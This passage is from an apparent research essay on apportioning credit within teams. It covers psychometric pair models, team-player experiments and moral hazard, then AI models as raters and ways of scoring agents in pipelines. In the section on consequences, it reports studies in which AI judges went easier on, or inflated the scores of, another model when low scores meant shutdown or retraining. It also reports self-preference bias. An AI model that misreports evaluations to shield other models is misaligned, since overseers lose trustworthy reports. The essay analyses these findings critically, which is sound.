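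Real work can fall between these types. Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones found that the impact of papers and patents typically lies near the *harmonic* average of the team members' individual citation indices, according to their abstract as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Watch out for the weakies!* (2019). For two authors with indices of 6 and 2, the harmonic average is 3 and the ordinary average is 4, so the weaker author counts for more. An index built this way predicted the impact of new papers and patents better than existing measures did. They also found that people tend to work with others of similar impact, which makes the rule harder to determine because if both authors have an index of 4, the harmonic average, ordinary average, minimum and maximum are all 4.

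For AI agents, the rule for combining individual results affects how much a bigger team helps. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) shows that the failure rate of independent agents falls exponentially with team size when one success is enough, but only polynomially when strong and weak answers offset one another.

### Pairs who also take the test alone

If we already know what Amir and Bea can do alone, their joint result shows how their work combined. Psychometric models of group work mostly rely on this.

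*Collaborative Group Versus Individual Assessment in Mathematics* (Webb, 1993) describes how several US states, including Connecticut and California, tried to add group assessment to their testing programmes, partly to use the group scores as indicators of individual performance. But a pair's score is a poor indicator of what either member knows unless we also know whether one of them could have earned it alone.

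Halpin and Bergner (2018), in *Psychometric Models of Small Group Collaborations*, proposed a model for pairs and applied it to a twelfth-grade mathematics test. Let p₁ and p₂ be the two members' chances of solving a question alone, which depend on their ability and on the question, much as in a Rasch model. Halpin's code, *cIRF functions*, gives the pair's chance as

w(p₁ + p₂) + (1 − 2w)p₁p₂

This is easier to interpret after rearranging:

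p₁p₂ + w[p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁)]

The pair always solves a question that both members could solve and never solves one that neither could. If only one member could solve it, the pair succeeds with probability w. So when w is 0 the pair needs both members, when w is 1 it needs only one, and when w is ½ its chance of success is the average of the two members' chances.

For example, suppose Amir would solve 80% of questions of a certain kind and Bea 50%. Under the model, the pair can solve between 40% (w = 0) and 90% (w = 1). If they solve 75%, then w is (0.75 − 0.40)/0.50 = 0.7. If talking leads them to answers that neither would have found alone, they could solve more than 90%, which the model cannot represent.

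The weight w describes the pair as a whole. If Amir can solve a question and the pair still gets it wrong, he may have explained it badly or Bea may have refused to listen, and w is low in either case. In *Assessing Outcomes and Processes of Student Collaboration*, Halpin (2016) considered giving each member a separate weight, one for questions only Amir can solve and one for questions only Bea can.

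Under a Rasch model, the results can't separate the two weights, however many questions the pair answers. In the example, the chance that only Amir can solve a question is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and the chance that only Bea can is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. In a Rasch model, this ratio of 4 to 1 is the same for every question. Raising Amir's weight by 0.1 and lowering Bea's by 0.4 therefore leaves the pair's chance of success unchanged on every question. The ratio varies if some questions distinguish more sharply than others between strong and weak students, as Halpin's code allows, but I expect the resulting estimates to be very imprecise.

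### What the mathematics data showed

The mathematics questions came from a US national assessment. In the 2016 version of the study, online crowd workers first took a test alone and then took a second test with a partner through text chat. Halpin counted a joint answer as right only if both partners entered the right answer, and checked which of four patterns each of 45 pairs matched:

| Pattern | Pairs |
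|---|---|
| As if they worked independently, so both had to solve the question | 6 |
| As good as the weaker member | 6 |
| As good as the stronger member | 16 |
| As if either member's solution was enough | 13 |
| None of these | 4 |

29 of the 45 pairs seem to have done at least as well as their stronger member would have alone. This is plausible for mathematics, where a right answer is often easy to recognise once explained. But the evidence is fairly weak. Everyone took the individual test first, and the two tests had different questions, so practice or an easier second test could look like good collaboration. Halpin also asked how distinct the four patterns are. If two people would solve 80% and 70% of the questions alone, the second and third patterns differ by two questions in a test of 20, which is about as much as a pair's score would vary by luck.

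For the published version, the analysis script *real data eg* estimates w for each pair, with a margin of error. It excludes two questions whose difficulty changed when people worked together and 13 sets of answers that were all correct or all incorrect.

The margins matter because w is hard to estimate from a short test. If Amir and Bea solve 75% of 20 joint questions and we know their individual chances exactly, the estimate of w is 0.7, with a 95% margin of error of almost 0.4 either way. Halpin simulated 500 pairs taking tests of 20 or 100 questions and warns that standard maximum-likelihood estimates of the weight can be very poor with the shorter tests. Some of the estimates diverged to infinity. An alternative method avoids this by assuming in advance that extreme weights are unlikely, which stabilises the estimates but makes them depend partly on that assumption.

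### Separating missing skills from bad teamwork

A pair can fail because neither member knows how to do the task or because they work together badly. Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Teamwork Cognitive Diagnostic Modeling*, try to distinguish these causes. A cognitive diagnostic model treats each skill as something a person either has or lacks, and estimates who has which skills from their pattern of right and wrong answers. Zhan and colleagues extend this to pairs. For a single joint answer to a question that needs one skill, their model is

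log odds of a right answer = baseline + effect × (number of members with the skill) + team term

The team term depends on the pair's teamwork quality, τ, and on one of three rules. A τ of zero adds nothing, and a negative τ means working together does harm.

| Rule | Neither has the skill | One has it | Both have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any member | 0 | τ | τ |
| Additive | 0 | τ | 2τ |
| All members | 0 | 0 | τ |

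Pairs can give one joint answer or answer separately after talking, and τ can be a free parameter or depend on observed behaviour, such as how often the members spoke. Combined with the three rules, these two choices give twelve models.

The names of the rules are slightly misleading. "All members" means that good teamwork only helps when both members have the skill, not that the weakest member sets the result. In a typical question from Zhan and colleagues' simulations, someone without the skill has a 10% chance of answering correctly and someone with it has a 90% chance. If one member of a pair has the skill and τ is zero, the pair's chance is 90% under all three rules. If τ is 1, it rises to 96% under the other two rules but stays at 90% under "all members".

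In simulations of 50 to 400 pairs, the models correctly classified whether a person had a given skill more than 90% of the time. They did worse when Zhan and colleagues used only the joint questions or only the individual ones. Adding questions improved the estimates of teamwork quality, but adding pairs hardly did, because the estimate of each pair's τ depends mainly on that pair's own answers. These results assume that the models are true, since the models themselves generated the data.

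Zhan and colleagues then tested 67 pairs of students on 18 abstract reasoning puzzles, nine solved alone and nine with their partner. In the joint puzzles, each partner saw only part of the pattern, and they sat back to back so that they had to talk. The models with a team term fitted better than one without it, and the additive rule usually fitted best. This does not establish that reasoning ability adds up in pairs, because the rules differ only in how teamwork quality enters. The test also had fewer joint questions than any of the simulations, and Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that its mix of skills may not be enough to identify everything in the model.

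Teamwork quality correlated at 0.40 with how often the partners spoke and at 0.84 with how many joint puzzles they answered identically. The second correlation is partly circular because the model that produced it gave a pair credit for a puzzle only if both partners answered correctly, which required their answers to match. The model also used the number of matching answers to predict teamwork quality.

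The models for joint answers assume, as Zhan and colleagues say, that both partners contribute equally, so they can't show who did more. Zhan and colleagues go beyond what the models can show when they discuss two pairs that each combined a strong and a weak member. One pair got every joint puzzle right. The other hardly improved, and they write that its strong member failed to lead effectively. But τ would be just as low if the weak member had ignored good advice.

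To separate the partners, a model needs data on what each of them did. *Assessment of Collaborative Problem Solving Based on Process Stream Data* extracts separate indicators for the individuals and the group from task logs, and gives each student in a pair their own ability. Like commit counts in student software projects, the logs record the work, so the model doesn't rely on results alone.

### Random teams and good teammates

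In *Team Players*, Weidmann and Deming (2021) ran what is probably the cleanest experiment of this kind, testing whether some people consistently make their teams do better than the members' individual skills predict.

Participants first took three tests alone. They memorised words, images and stories, found the maximum of an unknown function by trial and error, and completed patterns of shapes. They then came to a laboratory twice and worked in two different trios each time, on new versions of the same tasks. Weidmann and Deming drew the trios at random, except that each trio had one member from each third of that session's participants, ranked by skill. The final sample was 255 people in 343 teams.

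The analysis has three steps:

1. Predict each team's score on each task from its members' individual scores on that task.
2. Subtract the prediction from the actual score, and average the differences over the three tasks.
3. Average this result over all the teams that a person worked in.

The last figure is the person's *team player index*. A single team's surprising success could be due to any of its members or to how well the three got on. If Bea's teams keep beating their predictions as she is randomly assigned new teammates, Bea is probably the reason.

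Weidmann and Deming estimate that, after adjusting for individual skill at the task, someone one standard deviation better as a team player raises the team's performance by 0.13 standard deviations, about 65% of the effect of a one standard deviation improvement in individual skill. They simulated 5,000 random assignments of people to teams, and only 2.6% of the assignments produced an effect as large. Without the adjustment for individual skill, the effect is 0.24 standard deviations, which is the full benefit of getting a better teammate.

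The individual tests may have been too short and noisy to measure all of a person's skill, and any skill they missed would be counted as being a good team player. Adjusting each task for all three tests, instead of only the matching one, lowers the estimate to 0.11, and a correction for noise in the tests brings it to 0.16. So the effect is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

Weidmann and Deming also checked whether the index predicts success at a new task, breaking a number code, which 85 of the teams attempted. Teams whose average index was one standard deviation higher scored 0.145 standard deviations higher (standard error 0.109), but this was not statistically significant. The best member's index predicted the score about as well as the average did (0.162), and the worst member's predicted it less well (0.084). The standard errors are too large to tell which combination rule applies.

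The 0.13 describes how much people differ, but the index is a much less reliable measure of any one person. Weidmann and Deming call it relatively noisy after four teams. A rough calculation from their published coefficients puts its reliability at 0.2 or less, compared with about 0.7 for the average of four teammates' ratings. Reaching 0.7 would take around 40 teams per person. An employer could use this design to learn what good team players have in common, but not to choose between two candidates.

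People who score higher on the index seem to be better at reading emotions from photographs of people's eyes, a skill that correlated with the index at 0.16. IQ had almost no correlation with the index (0.05) once the analysis controlled for skill at the tasks.

Good team players may contribute partly by helping their teammates perform better. Teams that included someone with a high index were less likely to finish the shapes task early than teams without one (5% against 13%), and teams that finished early did worse. This evidence is somewhat circular, because a team that rushes and does badly lowers its members' indices. The memory task is a better test, because 92% of teams gave each member different material to memorise. People remembered more of their own material when their teammates were good at reading emotions, by 0.09 standard deviations for each standard deviation in the teammates'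 average score. If individuals were scored from a log of who memorised what, the person who remembered more would get the credit for that improvement instead of the teammates.

### A person's usual effect and one piece of work

All of these methods estimate something that a person carries from one team or question to the next. They can't show what each student did on a particular report, which is what a teacher marking that report wants to know.

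In the example of the three pairs, if Amir is lazy on his project with Carl and contributes 4 instead of his usual 6, that pair scores 6 instead of 8. Solving the equations as before then gives levels of 5 for Amir, 5 for Bea and 1 for Carl. Amir held back two points, but his level falls by only one. Carl's level also falls by one because of Amir's laziness, and Bea's rises by one because she wasn't on that project.

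If the pairs did many projects, occasional laziness would average out and the estimates would approach each person's usual contribution. They still wouldn't show that Amir was lazy on that one occasion. Each new project by a pair adds only one equation but two unknowns, which are the amounts each member contributed that time. More projects therefore can't determine who did what on each one, unless we assume that people contribute the same amount every time, which is what the teacher wants to check.

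Using someone's track record to divide the credit for a new report would mean marking by reputation. If Chloe usually improves her teams but did nothing this time, she would still get a high mark. Ratings and logs have many faults, but they can at least cover the work being marked.

### Incentives when only the joint result is visible

Individuals also have less reason to contribute if nobody can observe what each of them did. Holmstrom analysed this problem in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) for teams that divide what they produce among their members.

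Members who split the output equally can gain by slacking, as in Grieder and Schuhmacher's experiment. Suppose an hour's work by any of three members adds 30 to the output, and each member needs 20 in return to make up for the effort. A member who works gets back only 10 of the 30, so nobody works, although each of them would be 10 better off if everyone did.

No other way of dividing the output fully solves the problem. Every member will take the full value of their work into account only if each person's pay rises by one point whenever output rises by one point. With three members, total pay would have to rise by three points, but there is only one extra point to share.

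Holmstrom's solution is to stop requiring that the payments add up to the output. The notes *Holmstrom (1999)* describe one version, in which the members share the output equally if it reaches the efficient level, and each lose the whole shortfall if it doesn't. In the example, the efficient output is 90 and each member's share is 30. If Amir stays at home, output is 60 and everyone's pay drops by 30, to zero. He saves an effort worth 20 but loses 30 in pay, so he comes to work. If two people stay at home, everyone's pay is −30, which Border, in *Moral hazard in teams*, describes as fining the members.

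This gives everyone a reason to work without anyone having to find out who did what. But if one member shirks, the members have to give up the 60 they produced. They would be tempted to cancel the agreement and share the 60 after all, and if Amir expects this, the threat won't deter him. Holmstrom therefore has an outsider, such as the owner of a firm, enforce the agreement.

Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, showed that the solution can also fail when the members dislike risk. He considered an alternative, the "massacre" contract, which pays out the full output but punishes everyone except one member when the result is bad. A teacher could copy Holmstrom's scheme by failing every team whose report falls short of what its members could have written. All the students would then have a reason to work, but the teacher would have to know what they were capable of, and one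 lazy student in a team of four would make the other three fail even if they had done their share.

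## AI models as raters: severity, self-preference and shared error

Someone who runs an agent pipeline could ask AI models to rate the agents in it, much as a teacher asks students to rate their teammates. Researchers have mostly tested AI models as raters of separate pieces of work, such as essays, summaries and answers to questions. These are easier to rate because each has one author and the rater can read all of it, so a model that rates them badly is unlikely to rate teammates well.

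AI raters also allow better experiments than human raters do. A dozen models can each mark the same thousand essays three times, so no ratings are missing and any two raters can be compared on the same essays.

### How severe the models are

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 language models mark 2,377 student essays. 1,400 were in English, and 977 were Portuguese practice essays for a Brazilian national exam scored from 0 to 1,000. On the Brazilian essays, the most lenient model averaged 30 points above the human scores and the harshest 189 points below, a spread of 219 points.

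The table shows six of the 12 models. "Typical error" is the root-mean-square difference from the human score. The last column, calculated from the published figures, shows the error that remains after subtracting each model's average severity.

| Model | Average difference from human score | Correlation with human score | Typical error | Typical error, severity removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 | 183 | 180 |
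| Llama 4 Maverick | −40 | 0.53 | 165 | 160 |
| Qwen3 32B | −55 | 0.49 | 166 | 157 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | 0.56 | 216 | 158 |
| Nova Lite | −148 | 0.47 | 216 | 157 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 | 243 | 153 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest error of the 12 models before the correction and the smallest after it. Some of the remaining error comes from the human scores, because each essay had only one, taken from a website that corrects practice essays.

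Differences in severity accounted for 17% of the variance in the models' scores, and differences between essays for 60%. The models did better on this measure than the students in the four team studies, whose severity accounted for 20% to 36%, but they differed in severity much more than trained raters did. On the English essays, the average scores of two trained humans differed by about 1% of the scale, while those of the harshest and most lenient models differed by 15% to 33%. Comparing the extremes of 11 models with a single pair of humans exaggerates the gap, but the standard deviation of severity was still 8 to 15 times as large among the models.

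### Why agreement statistics miss severity

People usually check an AI rater by correlating its scores with human scores. The correlation doesn't change if the rater subtracts the same number from every score. If three essays deserve 500, 600 and 700 and a model gives them 300, 400 and 500, the correlation is a perfect 1. But with a pass mark of 600, the model fails two students who should have passed.

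All 12 models' scores correlated with the human scores at between 0.47 and 0.56, so a school that chose its model by correlation could pick the harshest or the most lenient one without noticing.

Weighted kappa, another common statistic, measures how often two raters choose the same category and penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Severity and erratic marking both lower kappa, so the number alone doesn't show which is the problem. Qwen3 32B and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had almost the same kappa (0.24 and 0.25), although Sonnet was 134 points harsher.

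As with human raters, a model's severity doesn't affect a ranking if the same model marks everything, but it does affect who passes when there is a pass mark. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all essays passed by the human score but failed by Nova Lite's. After a correction based on 100 human-marked essays, that figure fell to 10%, but another 16% passed by the corrected score and failed by the human one. The correction removes the model's average severity but not its other differences from the human scores on individual essays.

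Ten human-marked essays gave most of the benefit. They reduced the models' average error from 191 points to 167, while a hundred reduced it to 160. But a correction may not carry over to another task. Sonnet 4.6 was the harshest model on the Brazilian essays but ranked in the middle for severity among the 11 models that marked the English ones. Rewording the English marking instructions also changed the order of severity considerably (the rank correlation between the two orders was 0.56).

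### Predictions that failed

Sunkavalli wrote down the main hypotheses and tests before collecting the data, and several of the predictions failed.

Correcting for severity swapped 16 pairs of models in the ranking of agreement with humans, but the largest swap involved a difference of only 0.029 in kappa, and chance alone could produce differences of up to 0.107. The swaps are therefore not good evidence that the correction changes which model agrees best with humans. Smaller real changes remain possible, because the test could only detect differences above 0.107.

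Averaging repeated scores made the best model as accurate as a second trained human on only one of the four sets of English essays.

The result was less clear for halo, the tendency of a rater's scores for separate qualities, such as grammar and argument, to rise and fall together. When the models and two humans rated the same qualities of the same essays, no model showed more halo than the more halo-prone human. An initial comparison had suggested that the models showed more halo than human raters, but it used different essays and different qualities for the two groups. Asking for each quality in a separate call roughly halved the models' halo, a simple remedy when separate scores are needed for, say, effort and skill.

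### New versions of the same model

A company that provides a model can replace it with a new version, which may mark differently. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on the Brazilian essays:

| Change | Shift in average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

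All five shifts were larger than chance would explain. They went in both directions, even within the Sonnet family, so the severity of one version does not reliably predict the severity of the next. If a school switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two equally good classes, the second class would appear 133 points worse.

Agreement with humans, measured by kappa, clearly changed along with severity in four of the five cases. Sunkavalli had expected such shifts to be "silent", with severity changing while agreement stayed the same. A school that saw kappa drop could therefore tell that something had changed, but not whether the new version was harsher or more lenient.

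A more direct check is to have both versions mark the same essays, which then serve as anchor work. Twenty essays would detect four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time, while the smallest shift would need about a hundred. This is only possible while the old version is still available, and Claude Sonnet 4 became unavailable during the study. (All the models ran on one company's platform, so some of the shifts may come from changes in the software that runs the models.)

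### Rasch models of AI raters

Researchers have also fitted the many-facet Rasch model to AI ratings. In the Brazilian data, the infit statistics were between 0.11 and 0.78, so the ratings were too predictable, probably because of halo. Sunkavalli therefore checked the severity estimates against simple averages, which gave the same order of severity.

In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) fitted one Rasch model to the ratings of eight people and another to those of 17 small language models. Both groups had rated 1,600 news summaries for coherence, consistency with the source article, fluency and relevance. The two Rasch models fitted reasonably well, and their estimates of the summaries' quality were highly reliable (0.86 for the people and 0.95 for the language models). Yet the two sets of estimates correlated at only 0.37. If they had differed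 only by random error, the correlation would have been about 0.90, so the two groups must have been measuring partly different things.

Five of the eight humans were crowd workers, which partly explains the low rank correlation. The correlation rose to 0.69 when only the three experts and the seven largest language models were included.

Cong and colleagues also asked whether people and AI models find the same things hard to judge. They called a rating task hard if the ratings were far from what the Rasch model predicted from the quality of the summary, the severity of the raters and the difficulty of the criterion. How hard a task was for people correlated only weakly (0.15) with how hard it was for the AI models. With each group's median as the cutoff, consistency with the source was hard to rate for the AI models in 75% of cases and for people in 51%. Coherence was hard for the AI models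 in 35% of cases and for people in 57%. The largest of these AI models had 14 billion parameters, so stronger ones may check facts more consistently. But even when a model agrees well with people on average, we can't tell from that which of its individual ratings to trust.

Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, compared nine language models with the human raters of a large collection of social media comments. Ten questions about each comment ranged from whether its tone was negative to whether it called for genocide. A scale built only from the models' answers put the comments in nearly the same order as the human scale (a rank correlation of 0.92), but other results were less reassuring:

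- All nine models called comments hateful more readily than the median human. Compared with their own general tendency, they were especially quick to apply the label "hate speech" and generally slower to say that a comment dehumanised people or called for violence. A single severity figure per model hides this.
- For dehumanisation, violence and genocide, the thresholds between answers were out of order. This means that some middle answers were never the most likely choice for any comment. The models nevertheless agreed well about violence (0.76 on a scale where 1 is perfect), so agreement was no evidence that they were using the five answers as intended.
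- Reversing the order of the questions made four of the nine models significantly less likely to choose the more hateful answer.

All nine models also flagged comments about Muslims more readily than the human scale predicted. Sachdeva and Boudol could detect this only because human ratings had already fixed each comment's level of hatefulness. A Rasch model fitted only to the nine models' ratings would have scored the comments as more hateful, just as it would underrate Chloe if all her teammates underrated her.

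### Models that rate one another

In *AGENTS-AS-PEERS* (2026), Margalit, Avram and colleagues ran a complete round robin with 12 language models. Each model wrote 35 questions, answered all 420, and scored every model's answers from 1 to 10. The main condition, which hid the models' names and shuffled their answers, produced 12 × 420 × 11 = 55,440 peer judgments, excluding self-ratings.

To check the ratings against accuracy, Margalit and colleagues repeated the exercise with questions that have known answers. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the models' accuracy had a correlation of 0.904 with their average peer scores and 0.538 with their self-scores. On a set of mathematics problems, the correlation with peer scores was 0.873.

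Self-favouring could explain the gap, since most of the models scored their own answers higher than their peers did. But the comparison also puts self-scores at a disadvantage. Each model's self-score comes from a single, different rater, so differences in severity affect it fully. A peer score averages 11 raters, and any two models share ten of them. Ratings from one randomly chosen outsider per model would probably also have had a correlation below 0.904. Both correlations are uncertain because there are only 12 models. Rough 95% intervals are 0.69 to 0.97 for peer scores and −0.05 to 0.85 for self-scores.

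The models differed noticeably in severity, but neither of two corrections for it moved any model by more than two places in the ranking. The round-robin formula predicts this small effect, since with 11 other members, a model that is a full point harsher than the rest gains only 0.09 points.

Scores also depended on how the answers were presented. Showing the models' names raised some scores and lowered others. The first answer scored 0.39 points higher when the order was fixed than when it was shuffled. The same model always came first in the fixed order, so part of this increase may be specific to that model's answers rather than a general advantage of coming first.

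The 0.904 describes averages over 264 questions, and individual ratings are much less accurate. One of the researchers marked 540 answers to the models' own questions, and those marks correlated with the average peer scores at 0.52. Anyone assessing a single piece of work should expect a correlation closer to 0.52, although one person's marks are a noisy standard.

Every answer in this experiment had a single author, so the raters never had to decide how much of a good answer was due to the planner and how much to the coder. The results are therefore not evidence that models can divide credit for a joint product. Testing that would require asking AI judges about contribution directly.

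### Self-preference

When a model ranks its own answer first, that answer may actually be the best one. *Who Judges Matters* (2026), reviewing earlier work, notes that simple comparisons can mix bias with real differences in quality. Researchers have tried several ways to separate the two.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, compared each model's ranking of its own answer with other models' rankings of the same answer. Every model ranked its own answer more favourably than the other models did. Hiding who had written the answers removed only about 8% of the bias.

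*CAREBench* (2026), which tests how safely models respond on topics involving children, used a regression with separate terms for each judge's strictness and each responding model's quality. Across 7,489 decisions, judges were still somewhat less likely to call a response unacceptable if it came from their own model family.

Self-preference seems to be common but not universal. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) compared 20 models' choices between answers of equal quality. Eight favoured their own answers, nine favoured the other answer, and three showed no clear bias. Margalit and colleagues also found that a few models rated themselves about the same as their peers did, or lower. Anyone who relies on a particular model therefore has to test it.

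One proposed explanation for self-preference is that models prefer familiar text, meaning text whose words they can easily predict. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' own outputs with equally familiar outputs from others. Among the most familiar texts, the measure of self-preference was 1.48 for coding tasks and 1.03 for health questions, where 1 means no preference. Familiarity therefore can't fully explain self-preference, at least for code.

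Another possibility is that a model makes the same errors when it marks an answer as when it writes one. If it has wrongly learned that a drug is safe in pregnancy, it will recommend the drug and then approve the recommendation, even if it neither recognises nor favours its own work. This would explain why hiding names helps so little. Leaving out self-ratings would also not be enough when the planner, coder and checker all run on the same model, because their ratings of one another would have the same problem.

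### When the ratings have consequences

Ratings affect students' marks, which gives students a reason to rate strategically. There seems to be no 2026 experiment showing that attaching consequences to ratings makes AI models favour copies of themselves over other models. The closest evidence is about leniency towards AI models in general.

Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*, had three models judge whether 1,520 responses were safe. Some versions of the instructions included a one-sentence warning that low scores would lead to the model that wrote the responses being retrained or permanently shut down. The warning mostly made the judges more lenient. In 58 of 72 comparisons with neutral instructions, the number of responses they called unsafe fell or stayed the same.

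This result is weaker than it looks. The 58 include cases with no change, and several comparisons share the same baseline, so they aren't independent. The largest effect came from a different sentence, in which high scores would lead to the model's release to millions of users. With that sentence, one judge called 23.3% of subtly harmful responses unsafe, down from 33.1%. The judge might have been protecting other models, or it might become less critical whenever stakes are mentioned. Gupta and colleagues also didn't test whether judges were more lenient towards copies of themselves.

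*From Safety Risk to Design Principle* (2026) describes a study in which frontier models inflated another model's evaluation scores to keep it above the threshold for shutdown, although nobody had told them to protect it. This suggests that models may rate one another dishonestly when a rating decides what happens to the other model. The finding doesn't show that models favor copies of themselves, because the model they protect need not be a copy.

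### What shared errors cost

A short formula gives the limit that correlated errors place on averaging. Suppose each of k raters makes an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two raters correlate at ρ. The variance of the sum of the errors has k terms of σ², one for each rater, and k(k − 1) terms of ρσ², one for each ordered pair. Dividing by k² gives the error variance of the average:

σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/k]

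The second part shrinks as raters are added, but the first part never does. Independent raters would have an error variance of σ²/k, so k correlated raters are worth

k ÷ [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

independent ones. If ρ is 0.5, twelve raters are worth 12/6.5, or about 1.8, and no number of raters is worth more than two.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 questions that 100 people had also answered. Each question asked whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as an error if it differed from the human majority's. The models' errors had an average correlation (ρ) of 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. All nine agreed on 319 questions and were wrong on 9% of those. The models' majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single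 model.

Choosing models from different companies hardly helped. Each of the three most similar pairs combined models from different companies, and a panel with the best model from each family was equivalent to only 1.9 independent judges. Better methods of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges.

Some of these shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, since only 18% of the questions had an answer that at least 80% of people agreed on. But even on those clearer questions, the nine models were still worth only 2.7 judges. On a different test, where they chose the better of two responses, they were worth 2.0.

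Errors can also become correlated if raters see the same information about others' opinions. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) estimates how much each model's rating of a fixed answer changes when the model also sees peers' answers. If several judges read the same wrong answers and shift their ratings in the same direction, their later agreement adds little evidence that the ratings are correct.

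### Agreement between judges is not ρ

It is tempting to put the observed correlation between two judges' scores into the formula, but ρ is the correlation between their *errors*. Judges also agree because some work really is better. In the table, the variance of each judge's scores has three parts that add up to 100, and severity is left out:

| Real quality | Error shared by all judges | Each judge's own error | Correlation between two judges | ρ | Twelve judges are worth | Correlation of their average with real quality |
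|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 0 | 30 | 0.70 | 0 | 12 | 0.98 |
| 50 | 20 | 30 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 2.2 | 0.83 |
| 30 | 40 | 30 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 1.6 | 0.64 |

The judges agree equally well in all three cases, so we can't tell from their scores alone which case applies. This means we can't work out ρ from the average correlation of 0.61 between the judges in Margalit and colleagues' experiment. To estimate ρ, we need an independent measure of the truth, such as known answers or careful human marks.

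In the Brazilian essay data, the published variance components imply that two models' scores correlate at about 0.77, well above the 0.47 to 0.56 between models and humans. Shared model errors could produce this gap, but so could noisy human scores, and noise is probably part of the explanation. On the English essays, two trained humans correlated with each other at only 0.62 to 0.77, and the best models correlated with one of them at 0.51 to 0.69.

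### Why repeated calls don't make a model right

Using one model to mark the same essay repeatedly is the extreme case of shared error. The model is equally severe and misreads the essay in the same way each time, so averaging the scores removes only the random variation between calls. Much of that variation comes from temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses its words. Setting it to zero makes the scores much more stable without repeated marking.

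Nine of Sunkavalli's 12 models reached a reliability of 0.80 with a single call, and the other three needed two. Averaging three calls and removing a typical model's average severity still left an error of about 160 points on the Brazilian essays. Based on the published variance between calls, the error would have been about 164 points with one call and about 158 with an unlimited number.

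## Scoring agents by ratings and judges' reports

In a pipeline, the quality of an agent's work depends on its role and on the work it receives from other agents. A rater model has to account for both to compare a planner with a coder. Several systems score agents from their ratings of one another or from an AI judge's report, mostly to decide which agents or prompts to keep.

### Adding the role to the rater model

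Suppose AI model A is the planner, B is the coder and C is the checker, and several raters score their work on a form with a few ordered categories. The many-facet Rasch model then needs a term for the role:

ln(Pₖ ÷ Pₖ₋₁) = θₙ − γᵣ − αⱼ − δₜ − τₖ

Here γᵣ is the difficulty of earning a high rating in role r, and δₜ is the difficulty of task t. The other terms are the AI model's level, the rater's severity and the category's threshold, as before.

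If each AI model keeps one role, the ratings can't separate its level from the difficulty of the role. Adding 1 to both A's level and the planner's difficulty leaves every probability unchanged, however many tasks the pipeline does. The table shows two sets of values, in logits, that fit any such ratings equally well.

| AI model and role | Level, story 1 | Role difficulty, story 1 | Level, story 2 | Role difficulty, story 2 |
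|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, planner | 1.5 | 0.0 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| B, coder | 0.5 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| C, checker | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

B is the weakest of the three in story 1, but in story 2 it is the strongest and has the hardest job. A user who replaced B because of its low ratings might be removing the best model.

Rotating the models through the roles fixes this. In a second arrangement, B plans, C codes and A checks. B's plans should then get lower ratings than A's did if story 1 is true, and higher ratings if story 2 is true. These two arrangements are enough to link all the models and roles. A third, in which C plans, A codes and B checks, gives every model each role once, so role difficulty cancels out when we compare the models' averages. All three arrangements should use the same tasks, or differences in task difficulty could look like differences between models.

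The raters need links too. In a pipeline, the coder is well placed to rate the plan and the checker to rate the code. But if each rates only one role, we can't tell a harsh checker from a difficult coding role. Having every rater score the same set of transcripts solves this, as the anchor work does for student teams.

Few students would agree to write the same report three times, each time in a different role, and then mark other teams' transcripts. They would also remember the first version when they wrote the second. An AI agent can start each run with no memory of the last one, so the main drawback is the extra computation, since 50 tasks take 150 runs instead of 50.

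Rotation assumes that a model's advantage over the others is about the same in every role, which may well be false. A user who only wants to know which model should write the code can compare all three as coders without estimating role difficulty.

### When the coder inherits a bad plan

Rotation doesn't solve the second problem, which is that a coder who follows a bad plan produces bad code. Suppose the pipeline again has to merge two customer lists. A, B and C are equally good coders, and their code earns 8 out of 10 when the plan is sound. A and B write sound plans, but C's plans treat any two customers with the same name as duplicates, so code that follows them earns only 5.

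In the three arrangements above, A is always the one who codes C's plan. A therefore gets 5 as a coder, while B and C get 8. Using all six possible arrangements gives each coder two different planners, but the result is still wrong:

| Coder | With A's plan | With B's plan | With C's plan | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 8 | 5 | 6.5 |
| B | 8 | – | 5 | 6.5 |
| C | 8 | 8 | – | 8.0 |

C now looks like the best coder because it is the only one that never follows C's plans. Dev's harsh ratings helped him in the same way, because he was the only student he didn't rate. If we treat the planner as the rater, the round-robin formula also works here and gives all three coders the same score. A simpler solution is to give every coder the same saved plans, or to let two copies of C fill both roles.

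Adding judges doesn't help, because they all see the same faulty code. A judge who also reads the plan could allow for the error, but the rating would then depend on how well the judge traces it.

### DyLAN: passing peer ratings backwards

An early system for scoring agents by peer rating was DyLAN, which Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) presented in *A Dynamic LLM-Powered Agent Network for Task-Oriented Agent Collaboration*. Its agents work on the same task in rounds, and each agent sees the previous round's answers. DyLAN then scores the agents in three steps:

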